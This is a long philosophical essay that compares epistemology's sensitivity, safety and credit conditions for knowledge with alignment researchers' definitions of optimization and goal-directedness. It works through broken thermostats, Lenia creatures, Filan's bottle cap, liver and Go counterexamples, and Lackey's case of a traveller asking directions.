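The rule may also exclude too much. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) studies patterns in Lenia, a simulation in which every cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1. At each step, each cell's number goes up or down according to a weighted average of the numbers around it. Some patterns, which the researchers call creatures, hold their shape and glide across the grid.

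The researchers added regions that the surrounding cells couldn't read, so the creatures were in effect blind to parts of their world. They placed four creatures in ten such environments, starting each creature in 360 different directions. Three tended to turn away from the unreadable regions, and the fourth usually died when it met one. No rule in the simulation is designed to make creatures avoid these regions.

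To find out why the creatures turned, Cool and colleagues placed a blind patch, three cells by three, at each point of each creature's body. Patches on the right side generally made a creature turn left, and patches on the left made it turn right. Creatures made large turns only when they became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The spots that caused these turns lay next to spots where a patch killed the creature or it never recovered. The researchers treat the creature's normal shape as an attractor. After a disturbance, the creature returns to that shape but not necessarily to its old direction of travel, so one pushed close to the edge of its basin may recover facing another way.

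Lenia has no quantity that clearly corresponds to energy, so Heylighen's rule excludes these creatures even though they meet many of the traditional conditions for having a goal. Cool and colleagues would prefer to rank the creatures, living things and the ball in the bowl on a single scale, by the complexity of their attractors. This resembles Flint's view that optimization is a matter of degree. They haven't yet worked out such a measure, and four creatures facing one kind of disturbance provide little evidence to base it on.

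The researchers point out that the creatures might just as well have turned towards the blind regions. Nobody designed them to turn away. But an accidental origin needn't count against an ability. Tugby notes that on Nagel's kind of theory a system could arise by chance and still be goal-directed, and people can know what they see without having earned their eyesight. It is harder to say how much credit the creature deserves. Each of the four has its own version of the update rule, so comparing them can't separate the contribution of the creature's shape from that of the rule, just as it is hard to divide the credit between a ball and its valley.

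## A thermostat stuck at the right temperature: success that does not respond to the target

A woman sets her thermostat to 20 degrees, and the room soon reaches 20 degrees. But the thermostat is broken and would have brought the room to 20 wherever she had set the dial. She got what she wanted only because she happened to want the one temperature it produces. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) also uses a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, but to make the point that anyone can describe it as having the goal of doing so.

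A very similar example, usually credited to Bertrand Russell, is well known in the theory of knowledge. A man looks at a clock that shows three o'clock and believes that it is three. He is right, but the clock stopped at three some days ago. He has no reason to distrust it, but he doesn't know the time. Abel and colleagues don't mention the clock, but its hands fail to follow the time in much the same way that the room's temperature fails to follow the thermostat's dial.

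### Would he have believed it anyway?

If it had been ten past three, the man would still have believed that it was three, so his belief is insensitive. Pritchard calls Robert Nozick the foremost defender of sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. Nozick added a converse requirement, that the person would still have held the belief in slightly different circumstances where it was true, and said that a belief meeting both requirements *tracks* the truth. The man with the clock meets the converse requirement, because at three o'clock on any other afternoon he would also have believed that it was three. He fails only the sensitivity requirement, while someone reading a working clock meets both.

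To apply the condition, we suppose that the belief is false, change as little else as possible, and ask what the person would have believed by the same method. Keeping the method fixed stops a backup source of information from affecting the answer. Lottie's belief that her lottery ticket had lost, which she based on the odds, fails the condition, because the odds would have been the same if the ticket had won and she would still have thought it had lost. If she had relied on the newspaper instead, her belief would have passed, because she would have seen her own number there if she had won. Unlike safety, sensitivity gives these verdicts without assuming that a misprint would require a bigger change than a win.

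Pritchard says that problems like Ernie's rubbish, an example Sosa published in 1999, led philosophers to move from sensitivity to safety. Ernie's belief that the bag is in the basement responds to some things, since he would not believe it if he had left the bag in the kitchen. But once he has let go of the bag, nothing that happens to it can affect what he believes, just as the time cannot affect what the stopped clock shows. His belief and the belief based on the clock are both insensitive, yet Ernie seems to know where his rubbish is.

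A lot of everyday knowledge is like Ernie's. A cook who put a tray of water in the freezer last night knows this morning that it is ice, although she would think so even if the freezer had failed at midnight. Such beliefs can still be safe, because a sound chute or a good freezer would have to change considerably before it could fail without Ernie or the cook noticing. The man with the clock would have been wrong if he had looked a few minutes later. Pritchard thinks that one could reinterpret sensitivity to make it equivalent to safety, but that the result would be very different from Nozick's condition.

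A drawback of replacing sensitivity with safety is that safety requires only that a belief would still match the facts, not that it would respond to them. Alignment researchers have proposed several tests of whether a system responds to its target, and the broken thermostat is a useful case for comparing them.

### Turning the dial

A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have either of two faults. If its dial has jammed, it still measures the room's temperature and switches the heater on and off, but always to keep the room at 20. If its switch has jammed, the heater runs at constant power whatever the temperature. If the heater gives 1,000 watts and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, the room stays 10 degrees warmer than outside. It is therefore at 20 degrees whenever it is 10 outside.

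A working thermostat passes Flint's test of retargetability, since a slight turn of the dial gives it a new target and leaves it just as robust. A thermostat with a jammed dial also passes, because although its owner can't change the target, someone else could open the case and change the stored 20 to 18. Flint's definition doesn't specify who has to make the change.

More surprisingly, the jammed switch also passes. With the heater turned down to 800 watts, the room settles at 18 and returns to 18 after someone briefly opens a window. This room is much less robust than one with a working thermostat. When it is zero outside, a constant 1,000 watts lets the room fall to 10, while a thermostat with a 3,000-watt heater could keep it at 20 until it was −10 outside. But retargetability compares a system's robustness only with its own robustness before the change. The test therefore doesn't distinguish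 the broken thermostats from the working one. It does distinguish all three from the ball in the valley, which generally no tiny change will send elsewhere.

*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, objects that it is hard to use this property to find the part of a system that makes decisions, because changing almost anything will alter the outcome. The jammed switch is an example. If someone leaves a window ajar, so that the room loses 125 watts per degree, the room settles at 18, just as it would if someone turned the heater down to 800 watts. The test therefore doesn't show that the heater, rather than the window, sets the target.

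### If the heater cooled the room

Kenton and colleagues proposed a different test in 2022. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. In contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

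They work through the test with a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70.

If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the same choice succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter can make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

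Suppose that someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. Even a working thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. *Discovering Agents* concludes that a thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt when its action has a different effect. The broken thermostats are not agents for the same reason. Neither is the ball in the valley, if its policy is to roll down whatever slope is beneath it, since it would do so wherever the slope led.

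Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would probably have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, they generally count the reinforcement learning process as an agent but not the trained policy, because the policy usually stays fixed after training. Including the design process does distinguish a working thermostat from one with a jammed switch, because the jammed switch would have stayed on no matter what the designers had planned. But whether a thermostat qualifies then depends on how it came to exist. An identical thermostat that came together by accident would not qualify, although it would heat the room just as well.

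Ernie does better on the adaptation test than on sensitivity. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change in a single episode, which the mouse has no chance to learn about, from a lasting change, to which it can adapt. One undetected jam in the chute is a change of the first kind, so Ernie can't respond to it. If the chute jammed every week, he would soon find out and stop assuming that his rubbish had reached the basement. However, the man with the stopped clock would also adapt once he found out that it had stopped. The adaptation test assesses how people form beliefs over many occasions, so we can't use it to decide which of the two has knowledge on this occasion.

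### How well a goal predicts what a system does

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, criticised its method in 2024. The method requires someone to label certain variables in advance as "mechanisms", meaning those that determine how the other variables behave. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the model includes such variables. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer. Their own measure, which gave the fair coin flipper 0 bits and the skilled one 10, instead scores how much better one can predict a system's choices from a goal than by random guessing.

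They don't apply it to thermostats, but the calculation is short. Suppose that the room starts each trial at 19 degrees. If the heater comes on, the room reaches 20, and if it stays off, the room falls to 18. The owner sets the dial to one of these two temperatures. For a choice between two options, the score in bits is

1 + the average of log₂ (probability that the best-fitting model gave to the option taken).

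A working thermostat always matches the dial, so the best model predicts every choice with certainty and the score is 1. Both kinds of broken thermostat heat the room every time. If the dial is at 20 on nine trials in ten, a broken one matches it 90% of the time, so its score is 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.53.

| How often the owner chooses 20 | Working thermostat | Broken thermostat |
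| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit |

These scores assume that the goal is to match the dial. If the goal is for the room to be at 20 regardless of the dial, the first row reverses, so the broken thermostat scores 1 bit and the working one scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues anticipate this when they say that one can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions only if the variables its goal may depend on include the instruction.

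The last row shows the measure's main weakness. If the owner never touches the dial, the two thermostats behave identically and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that they measure behaviour only in the conditions that occur, and suggest that changing those conditions deliberately, as *Discovering Agents* does, might separate true goals from spurious ones. The measure doesn't exclude the ball either. If someone treats the direction in which it rolls as a choice, the ball gets the maximum score because it always rolls towards the bottom.

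Later work has tried to separate a system's goals from its capabilities. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt and colleagues first test what a system can do in controlled conditions, then compare its behaviour with the best it could manage given those capabilities. This is a fairer test of a thermostat whose heater is too weak for a freezing night. But it may also overrate the jammed switch, which does as well as it can because it can do only one thing. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar difficulty with a stone that supposedly craves cheese but, because it can't move, behaves exactly as it would without the craving.

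### Any behaviour suits some goal

20 degrees is at least a natural goal to attribute to the thermostat. Abel and colleagues point out that one could equally say a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. More generally, any behaviour is optimal for some goal. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* doesn't regard this as a serious challenge, but says a good definition has to clarify it.

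There are two ways to produce such a trivial goal, and they need different answers. One is to assign the same value to every outcome. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have known since about 2000 that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with anything a system does. MacDermott and colleagues' measure handles this case well. Such a goal doesn't help predict choices, so every system scores zero for it.

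The other way is to tailor the goal to the behaviour. For example, if the jammed switch is given the goal of keeping the heater on, that goal perfectly predicts what the switch does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the researcher define goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions, and they mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

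Excluding actions still leaves many possible goals. As MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in their simulated world, the score for the programmed goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but the score for the best-fitting goal that an algorithm found stayed between 32 and 36. The programs always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better than the programmed one. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this ambiguity is general. We can ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and we can ask similar questions about a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees. Some of these questions can be tested, though. Replacing the cheese with a biscuit would help to show whether the mouse was merely hungry.

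### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that every verdict about agency depends on earlier commitments, which they call a *reference frame*. They start from four conditions, based largely on 2009 work by Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behavior to pursue them. They argue that a person must make a choice before applying any of these conditions.

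Whether a thermostat is an agent can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. *Discovering Agents* counts it as an agent only if the system includes its designers. The paper also acknowledges that which variables count as decisions or goals depends on which variables the model contains. If a model of a heated room leaves out the owner's comfort, the temperature may appear to be the final goal. Any account of goals also needs a principle for excluding trivial ones. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, since it turns the heater off when the room is warm, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

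Other recent papers also judge thermostats by different standards. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a thermostat partial credit for feedback, because it senses the effect of its own switching, but places it below the minimum for an agent because it can't assess whether a change in temperature matters. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) excludes thermostats because they only react and have no internal means of evaluating alternatives. It argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an agent, partly because the best poker player can still lose through bad luck. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that in approaches such as Kenton and colleagues', the interpretation may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

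These papers all accept that a thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heater accordingly, but they disagree about whether that is enough for agency. Whether the room's temperature follows the dial is a narrower question, which anyone can answer by turning the dial once someone has specified which settings to try. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that formal measures of goal-directedness make the interpretation explicit by specifying the goal they measure against.

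Abel and colleagues have a good case that people must make these choices, but their case for calling the choices arbitrary is weaker. An owner who wants to control her room's temperature has an obvious reason to vary the dial. Abel and colleagues also offer no rule for agency like the one in physics that converts a speed measured in one reference frame into the speed measured in another. They leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work, and they recognise that some principles for choosing a frame may be easier to defend than others.

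### Responsiveness and ability

Pritchard added the ability condition because a belief can be safe without being the believer's own achievement. Testing whether the belief responds to the facts supplies part of what safety leaves out. If someone held Temp's room at a different temperature, his broken thermometer would not register it, but a working one would. Pritchard doubts that any condition about nearby possibilities can capture this direction of fit. An experiment like those in *Discovering Agents* can capture it, because it overrides whatever normally controls the temperature, including Temp's helper.

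Even so, a belief can respond to the facts without being a product of ability. Alvin's belief that he has a brain lesion is one example, but there are more ordinary ones. Suppose a factory whistle blows at three every afternoon, and the man looks at the stopped clock only when he hears it, though he has never noticed that it blows on a schedule. His belief that it is three is now safe. It also responds to the time, because he would not have looked at ten past three.

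Whether his belief is sensitive depends on how we describe his method. Looking at the clock would have misled him at ten past three, but looking at the clock when the whistle blows never misleads him. We make the same kind of choice when we draw a boundary around a thermostat. However we describe the method, it seems wrong to say that he learns the time from a stopped clock. The ability condition gives a reason. He is right because the whistle makes him look up at three, and his skill at reading clocks would have given him the same belief at any hour.

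## A bottle cap, a liver and a Go player: asking what would happen without the part

A natural way to find out what something contributes to a result is to imagine it gone and see how much worse the result would be. Without the factory whistle, for example, the man with the stopped clock would not have been right about the time. Some definitions of optimization use this kind of test. In the version Filan states in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a system optimizes for a goal if and only if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or had its parts scrambled at random. Yudkowsky's measure is similar, since its default distribution describes a world without the optimizer.

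Filan thinks the test goes wrong in both directions. Some things pass it without optimizing, and some optimizers fail it.

### The cap and the liver

The first counterexample, which Filan owes largely to the researcher Abram Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. If the cap were missing or had a hole, the water would probably evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over, so the cap passes the test for the goal of keeping the water in. But Filan says the cap is just a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

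Filan admits that the example isn't very compelling. Yudkowsky could exclude the bottle cap, as he does the double-headed coin, because a short description covers everything it does. But Filan is uneasy about excluding things for that reason, because a program that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that anyone with the source code could predict, should surely still count as an optimizer.

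His second example is his own liver, which nobody can describe as briefly as a bottle cap. Without it he would die, earn nothing and have much less money in the bank. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. The test therefore implies that his liver is optimizing his bank balance about as well as a liver can. But it seems more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

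Flint replies to both examples in *The ground of optimization*. An optimizing system must have a target set smaller than its basin. For the bottle, the target set is every arrangement in which the water is inside, and the basin is the same set. If someone moves one molecule of water outside, nothing brings it back. The water stays where it is, as the molecules of a rock on a beach stay bound together.

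That is right if the goal is to keep the water in. But the bottle also has a target that Flint doesn't consider, which is the set of arrangements with the water pooled at the bottom. If someone shakes the bottle, water splashes up the sides and then runs back down. The basin is the larger set of arrangements with the water anywhere inside, so the bottle is an optimizing system of the same weak kind as the ball in the valley. Without the cap, a hard shake would throw some of the water out permanently. The cap is therefore a necessary part of an optimizing system, which is also how Flint sees the liver.

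In the liver example, Flint treats the man and the whole economy as one system. It is an optimizing system because the man can overcome many obstacles to making money, and the liver is one of its necessary parts. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver does the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true "engine of locomotion". He would rather drop the concept of an optimizer and ask only about whole systems.

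This is convincing about the planet and the star but less so about the car. No single part makes the car move, but the driver, not the fuel pump, steers it. Flint himself separates a robot from the vase it moves, and his idea of retargetability suggests an answer to Filan. A small change to the man's brain might make him give his money away as persistently as he now earns it, whereas a small change to his liver would leave him healthy or make him ill. The liver affects how well he pursues money but hardly affects whether money is his goal.

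### Three repairs

One commenter pointed out that powerful optimizers produced both of Filan's examples, since manufacturers designed the bottle cap and natural selection shaped the liver. The commenter suggested that passing the removal test shows only that a system is downstream from an optimizer of the goal. Filan replied that this still gives absurd results. There would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the earth's crust, but the crust isn't downstream from anything that optimizes for Holiday Inns. The commenter then added a requirement that the optimizer be among the system's causes.

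The addition deals with the earth's crust. The liver is harder, because a man may give up drinking to keep his job, and the state of his liver then does depend on someone who is optimizing his income. The larger difficulty is that the addition doesn't address Filan's question, which was whether a trained network runs its own search, since the network is downstream from an optimizer whether or not it runs one.

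Another commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. It would stay on in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, including some in which people were trying hard to remove it. On this proposal, a genuine optimizer succeeds across a wide range of environments, some of them hostile. This is the same idea as Flint's robustness, and someone still has to choose the range of environments. The proposal also doesn't clearly exclude the liver, since a healthy liver supports its owner's income in almost any job, in any country and on many diets.

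Filan suggests that a definition should refer to how a system works inside. He counts gradient ascent as optimization because he can see that each step improves the objective a little. Nothing in a bottle cap takes such steps. A liver does something similar for blood sugar, storing sugar when there is too much and releasing it when there is too little. Since no step in that process responds to a bank balance, looking inside gives the sensible answer that the liver regulates several things but not money.

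The suggestion also needs a range of starting points. In Flint's square-root program, one pass of the loop from an estimate of 22 reduces (x² − 2)² from about 232,000 to 172,000. From an estimate of 23, the same line of code raises it from about 278,000 to 419,000. So "each step improves the objective" can be true of the code only for a specified set of starting points.

### The master behind the player

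Filan's counterexample in the other direction comes from moral philosophy. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea, which many people find obvious, that a person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done something else. He used a kind of story now named after him. In Filan's version, Alice decides to kill Bob and shoots him. She doesn't know that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, yet she seems fully responsible because she made the decision herself.

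In Filan's Go example, he is playing well, imagining what would follow from each move and choosing the moves that make him likelier to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if Filan starts playing really bad moves, dies or vanishes. Shin would be even likelier to win, so removing Filan would improve his side's chances, but it would be absurd to conclude that Filan is optimizing to lose.

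To see how much the test depends on the bystander, suppose Filan beats this opponent 60% of the time and never plays badly enough for anyone to step in.

| Who is standing behind him | Chance of winning with him | Chance of winning without him | What the removal test implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 60% | 0% | He is optimizing to win |
| A player exactly as good | 60% | 60% | He is optimizing for neither result |
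| Shin Jinseo | 60% | 99% | He is optimizing to lose |

He thinks the same thoughts and plays the same moves in every row. If the default is the chance of winning without him, a win scores 0.74 bits on Yudkowsky's measure in the second row and 0.014 in the third. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues built on random choices doesn't obviously avoid this problem. If the model of the game includes Shin, someone who wanted his side to win would do best by playing terribly right away, so good moves look like the choices of someone who wants to lose.

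Filan thinks Flint's definition copes with the example, at least if the opponent is weaker than he is. It classifies the room correctly, since the players and the board tend towards a win for Filan's side and Shin's presence makes that tendency more robust. But it would classify the room in the same way if Filan were asleep in his chair. The definition avoids misclassifying Filan only because it is applied to the whole room and not to him individually.

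A commenter on Filan's post questions whether the Go player is a counterexample. If the player wanted his side to win by any means, the commenter argues, then failing to hand over to Shin is a shortcoming in his optimization. If we still want to call him a good optimizer, we can say he has a different goal, such as winning the game himself or having fun. The removal test then works, because he can't win the game himself if he isn't there. The commenter acknowledges that this could go too far, since we could describe anyone as optimizing for exactly what they do, and suggests allowing only simple goals, as Kosoy has done mathematically.

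We could find out which goal Filan had by telling him about Shin. If he plays on, he wanted to win by himself. If he gives up his seat, he wanted his side to win, and he presumably wanted that before he knew. In the second case, he was choosing good moves to help his side win, though it would have been more likely to win without him, so the counterexample stands.

The commenter accepts that mistaken agents are a problem for this approach and gives a starker example. A woman has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every kind of evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. On a naive reading of her behaviour, her goal is to destroy paintings. To avoid this conclusion, we have to ask what the button would do on average across all the worlds in which someone might receive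 such evidence. That requires a probability for each world. If we use the same probabilities for everyone, people who started from different ones will look foolish. If we use the woman's own, we first have to extract them from her mind. The commenter thinks this is the core of the problem. It also leads back to Filan's view that we need to look inside.

Engineers run removal tests on neural networks, and the two kinds of counterexample correspond to two ways of misreading the results. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information stored in their Sokoban network's path channels, its success rate dropped sharply. That drop alone shows only that the network needed the channels, as Filan needs his liver. The better evidence of planning was that the channels recorded where boxes would go. Erasing other channels caused a smaller drop, but this doesn't prove that those channels did little,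 because another part of the network might have taken over, as Shin would have.

### What the grandmother saw

Backups cause the same problem for sensitivity, as Nozick himself noticed. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, he would stay away and the family would tell her he was well, to spare her worry. She would then falsely believe that he was well, so her actual belief is insensitive, even though she can see that he is well.

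Nozick solved this by keeping her method fixed. If the boy were ill and she looked at him, she would see that he was ill. The family's lie no longer counts, because believing what they tell her is a different method. We could repair the removal test in the same way, by scrambling the player's moves while keeping Shin behind the chair.

Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, argues that this only postpones the problem. He treats the grandmother as a case of *preemption*, in which one cause acts before another can. For example, a thrown rock breaks a window that a bird would otherwise have flown into and broken. We can exclude the bird by considering only rocks, but a second person may have been about to throw a rock. Similarly, suppose that if the grandson had been ill, he would have sat reading, and his grandmother would have thought he was just absorbed in his book. Looking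 at him would then have misled her, although she actually sees him running around the garden.

One could describe her method more narrowly, as watching him run around. Barrington then supposes that if the boy were ill, he would have run sluggishly and she would have thought he was putting on weight. If her method is watching him run at full speed, we have to imagine an ill boy doing the same, and nobody could tell by looking that he was ill. A very narrow description therefore makes every belief insensitive, while a broad one lets in a backup. The Go player can have backups too, since he might have spotted another winning move if he hadn't spotted the first.

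In *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in the Sensitivity Subjunctives*, Zhao distinguishes two places to put the restriction. We can suppose that the boy is ill *and that his grandmother looks at him*, then ask what she would believe. Or we can suppose only that he is ill, then ask whether she would believe *by looking* that he was well. Both versions give the right answer if she has good eyes. But suppose her sight is so bad that she can hardly tell a sick person from a healthy one. The second version still counts her belief as sensitive, because if the boy were ill she would rely on her family, not her eyes. The first version avoids this mistake, but it denies that Ernie knows his rubbish is in the basement. Zhao concludes that neither version works for every case.

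The second version would also make the removal test useless. Without Filan, his side could not have won *through his moves*, and that would be true even if he had won by placing stones at random.

Barrington notes that the philosopher David Lewis had a better way of handling preemption in his theory of causation. Lewis looked for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before, instead of asking whether the last event depends on the first. A chain runs from the boy's health through the grandmother's looking at him to her belief, and the family isn't part of it. In the Go game, the chain runs from the player's thinking to his stones on the board, which Shin never touches. This is close to the test that separated the square-root program's own steps from a lucky memory error, and it also requires a record of what happened inside.

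### A demon who does nothing

Epistemologists have also used Frankfurt's device against safety. *Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus 2012) recounts an early example by Juan Comesaña. Andy is giving a Halloween party in a house that is hard to find, so he has Judy stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. A guest nearly dresses up as Michael but changes his mind. Judy tells him to go left, and he believes her. Comesaña says the guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have formed the same belief in the same way and been wrong.

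Kelp's version is closer to Frankfurt. *Is epistemic safety threatened by Frankfurt cases?* (Faria, 2020) describes a demon who wants his enemy, Mary, to read 8:20 on the kitchen clock when she comes downstairs. The demon is lazy, so he will set the clock to 8:20 only if she comes down at some other time. She comes down at exactly 8:20, so the demon does nothing and she reads the right time from a working clock. Kelp says she knows the time, but she would have been wrong if she had come down a minute earlier or later.

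Bogardus rejects both examples because the danger was over before anyone formed a belief. He compares the party guest to someone who finds a gas mask just as poisonous gas comes under the door. That person was in serious danger a moment earlier but can breathe safely with the mask on. Likewise, once the guest has decided against the costume, he can safely believe what Judy tells him.

The distinction is fair, but it may also make Barney's belief count as safe. Once he has stopped opposite the one real barn, the danger of looking at a façade also seems to be over, yet safety was supposed to explain why he doesn't know. Kelp argues that any version of safety strict enough to exclude Barney will also exclude Mary, and that if it is loosened to admit Mary, it will be hard to exclude Barney.

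In Bogardus's own example, the danger is still present. Smith's office has the world's most accurate clock, which relies on a very sensitive radiation sensor. Someone has left a radioactive isotope nearby that could decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze showing 8:22. Smith arrives at some point between 8:20 and 8:25, with each minute equally likely. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, and reads the correct time. If the clock had already frozen, it would have shown the wrong time in four of those five minutes. Bogardus thinks she plainly knows the time, and concludes that knowledge need not be safe.

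He adds that several theories would agree, including Greco's, but that is doubtful. Greco says that Barney's eyesight isn't a reliable ability in a district full of façades, and he could say the same about reading a clock that is about to freeze. Smith is in the same position as Pritchard's pianist, who plays well in a room that may flood at any moment. People who think Barney knows will probably say that Smith does too, and the example gives people who disagree little reason to change their minds.

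Faria defends safety by denying that Mary knows. He says the clock is as good as stopped for her purposes, since it would have shown 8:20 whenever she looked. Kelp replies that the clock is working, and changes the story so that the demon interferes only if she comes down before 8:20. The clock would then have shown the right time if she had come down at 8:21 or later. Faria still sees too much luck, and proposes that a belief is at risk if it is false in at least half of the nearby situations in which the person holds it on the same basis.

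Whether Mary's belief meets that standard depends on which cases we count. Suppose she could equally easily have come down at any minute from 8:18 to 8:22. The demon would have deceived her at 8:18 and 8:19, so if we count all five cases, she would have been wrong in two of them, which is below Faria's threshold. If we count only the three cases in which she would have believed that it was *8:20*, she would still have been wrong in two, which is above it. Faria's wording supports the second count. Safety theorists need the first kind of count for the broken calculator, because the belief that 12 × 13 is 156 could never have been false. Faria's threshold is also generous, since by that standard Lottie's belief about her lottery ticket is hardly at risk.

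The demon would have made Mary wrong, whereas Shin would have made Filan's side more likely to win. Neither does anything, but the presence of each changes the outcome of a test based on what would have happened otherwise. Filan doesn't mention the epistemologists' cases, but his conclusion about optimization resembles theirs about knowledge: a success can be someone's own even if a bystander was ready to change the result.

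### Hearts, livers and credit

If asking what would have happened without a part doesn't show whose success it was, we need another way to tell. Mary could not read a clock without a beating heart, so her heart passes the removal test for her belief, just as the liver does for the bank balance. But nobody would say that she knows the time because of her heart, so the ability condition has to exclude parts like the heart.

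Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, does this through salience, an idea he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's work on blame. A review of Greco's later book *Achieving Knowledge* adds that when we praise or blame people, we look to what they did rather than to standing conditions, such as the oxygen that a fire needs. A beating heart is a standing condition. People who misread clocks have one too, so it rarely helps to explain why someone read a clock correctly.

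Salience also works for cases with inactive bystanders. A good explanation of the Go player's win includes his moves and leaves out Shin, who did nothing. Likewise, the grandmother is right about the boy because she looked at him.

The liver is a harder case than it first seems. If asked why Filan has money in the bank, we would mention his work, not his liver. But suppose a man's liver fails, he is too ill to work for two years, and a transplant lets him return to his job. If asked why his savings are growing again, we would rightly mention the new liver. It is now the salient cause, yet it is no more optimizing for his wealth than the old one was.

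Greco's theory also requires that a success reveal abilities of a given kind to earn credit of that kind. He describes two catches by the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. In one, Griffey leaps at the wall and catches the ball as he dives. In the other, he trips and falls on his face, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. The removal test treats the catches alike, because neither would have happened without him. Greco gives athletic credit only for the first, because only that catch reveals athletic ability. Similarly, a new liver may be the most important cause of a man's recovery, but the recovery reveals an ability to process toxins, not an ability to make money.

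This gives the right answer because we already know what livers do. Greco can rely on a familiar list of intellectual abilities, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and ask whether one of them is an important part of why a belief is true. Someone examining an unfamiliar neural network has no such list. She may find that a part is necessary, and even that it is the most striking cause of the network's success. But she would still have to work out what the part does to tell whether it steers towards the goal or only keeps the rest of the network running.

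## A traveller who asks for directions: success owed mostly to someone else

A heart or a liver earns no credit for a true belief because it contributes no intellectual ability. Credit is harder to divide when two people both use their intellectual abilities but one of them is responsible for nearly all of the success. Jennifer Lackey published a much-discussed example in 2007. Morris has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult he sees, who happens to be a lifelong resident and knows the city extremely well. She tells him the tower is two blocks east of the station, and he believes her without hesitation. Pritchard tells a similar story about a traveller called Jenny.

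Morris now seems to know where the tower is, but his belief is true mainly because the passer-by knows Chicago. All he did was choose someone to ask and understand her answer.

### Lackey's dilemma

Virtue epistemologists want to say that people who know something deserve credit for being right, and that people like Edmund, who was right by luck, don't. In *Knowledge and Credit* (2009), Lackey argues that no standard of credit fits all the cases. If a person deserves credit only when her own ability is the main reason she is right, Edmund gets no credit, as he should, but neither does Morris, and we would have to say that Morris doesn't know where the tower is. If her ability only has to play some part, Morris gets credit, but so does Barney, whose eyesight did far more to make him right about the barn than Morris's ability did to make him right about the tower.

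The second half of this dilemma assumes that Barney doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Sosa thinks Barney does know, as did most participants in experiments on similar cases. To challenge Sosa's view, Lackey needs examples in which luck intervenes between ability and success, and she gives some of these too.

### How carefully Morris chose

The quickest way to answer the objection is to deny that Morris knows. Wayne Riggs does so in *Two problems of easy credit* (2009), where he calls it "terrible epistemic practice" to believe a stranger picked at random. Lackey replies that Morris isn't that gullible. He would not have believed the passer-by if she had been obviously drunk or had told him that the tower was in France, and he has some idea of how reliable people are when they give directions.

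In his first reply, in 2007, Greco credited Morris with this kind of discernment. He argued that people gain knowledge from testimony only if they can reliably tell good sources from bad ones, so their success is partly their own. Lackey thinks this reply fails however much discernment Greco requires. If Morris only has to avoid asking toddlers and drunks, he can do that, but this ability doesn't explain why he believes the tower is two blocks east and not two blocks west. If he has to tell a knowledgeable local from a confident one with no sense of direction, he can't, and hardly anyone can.

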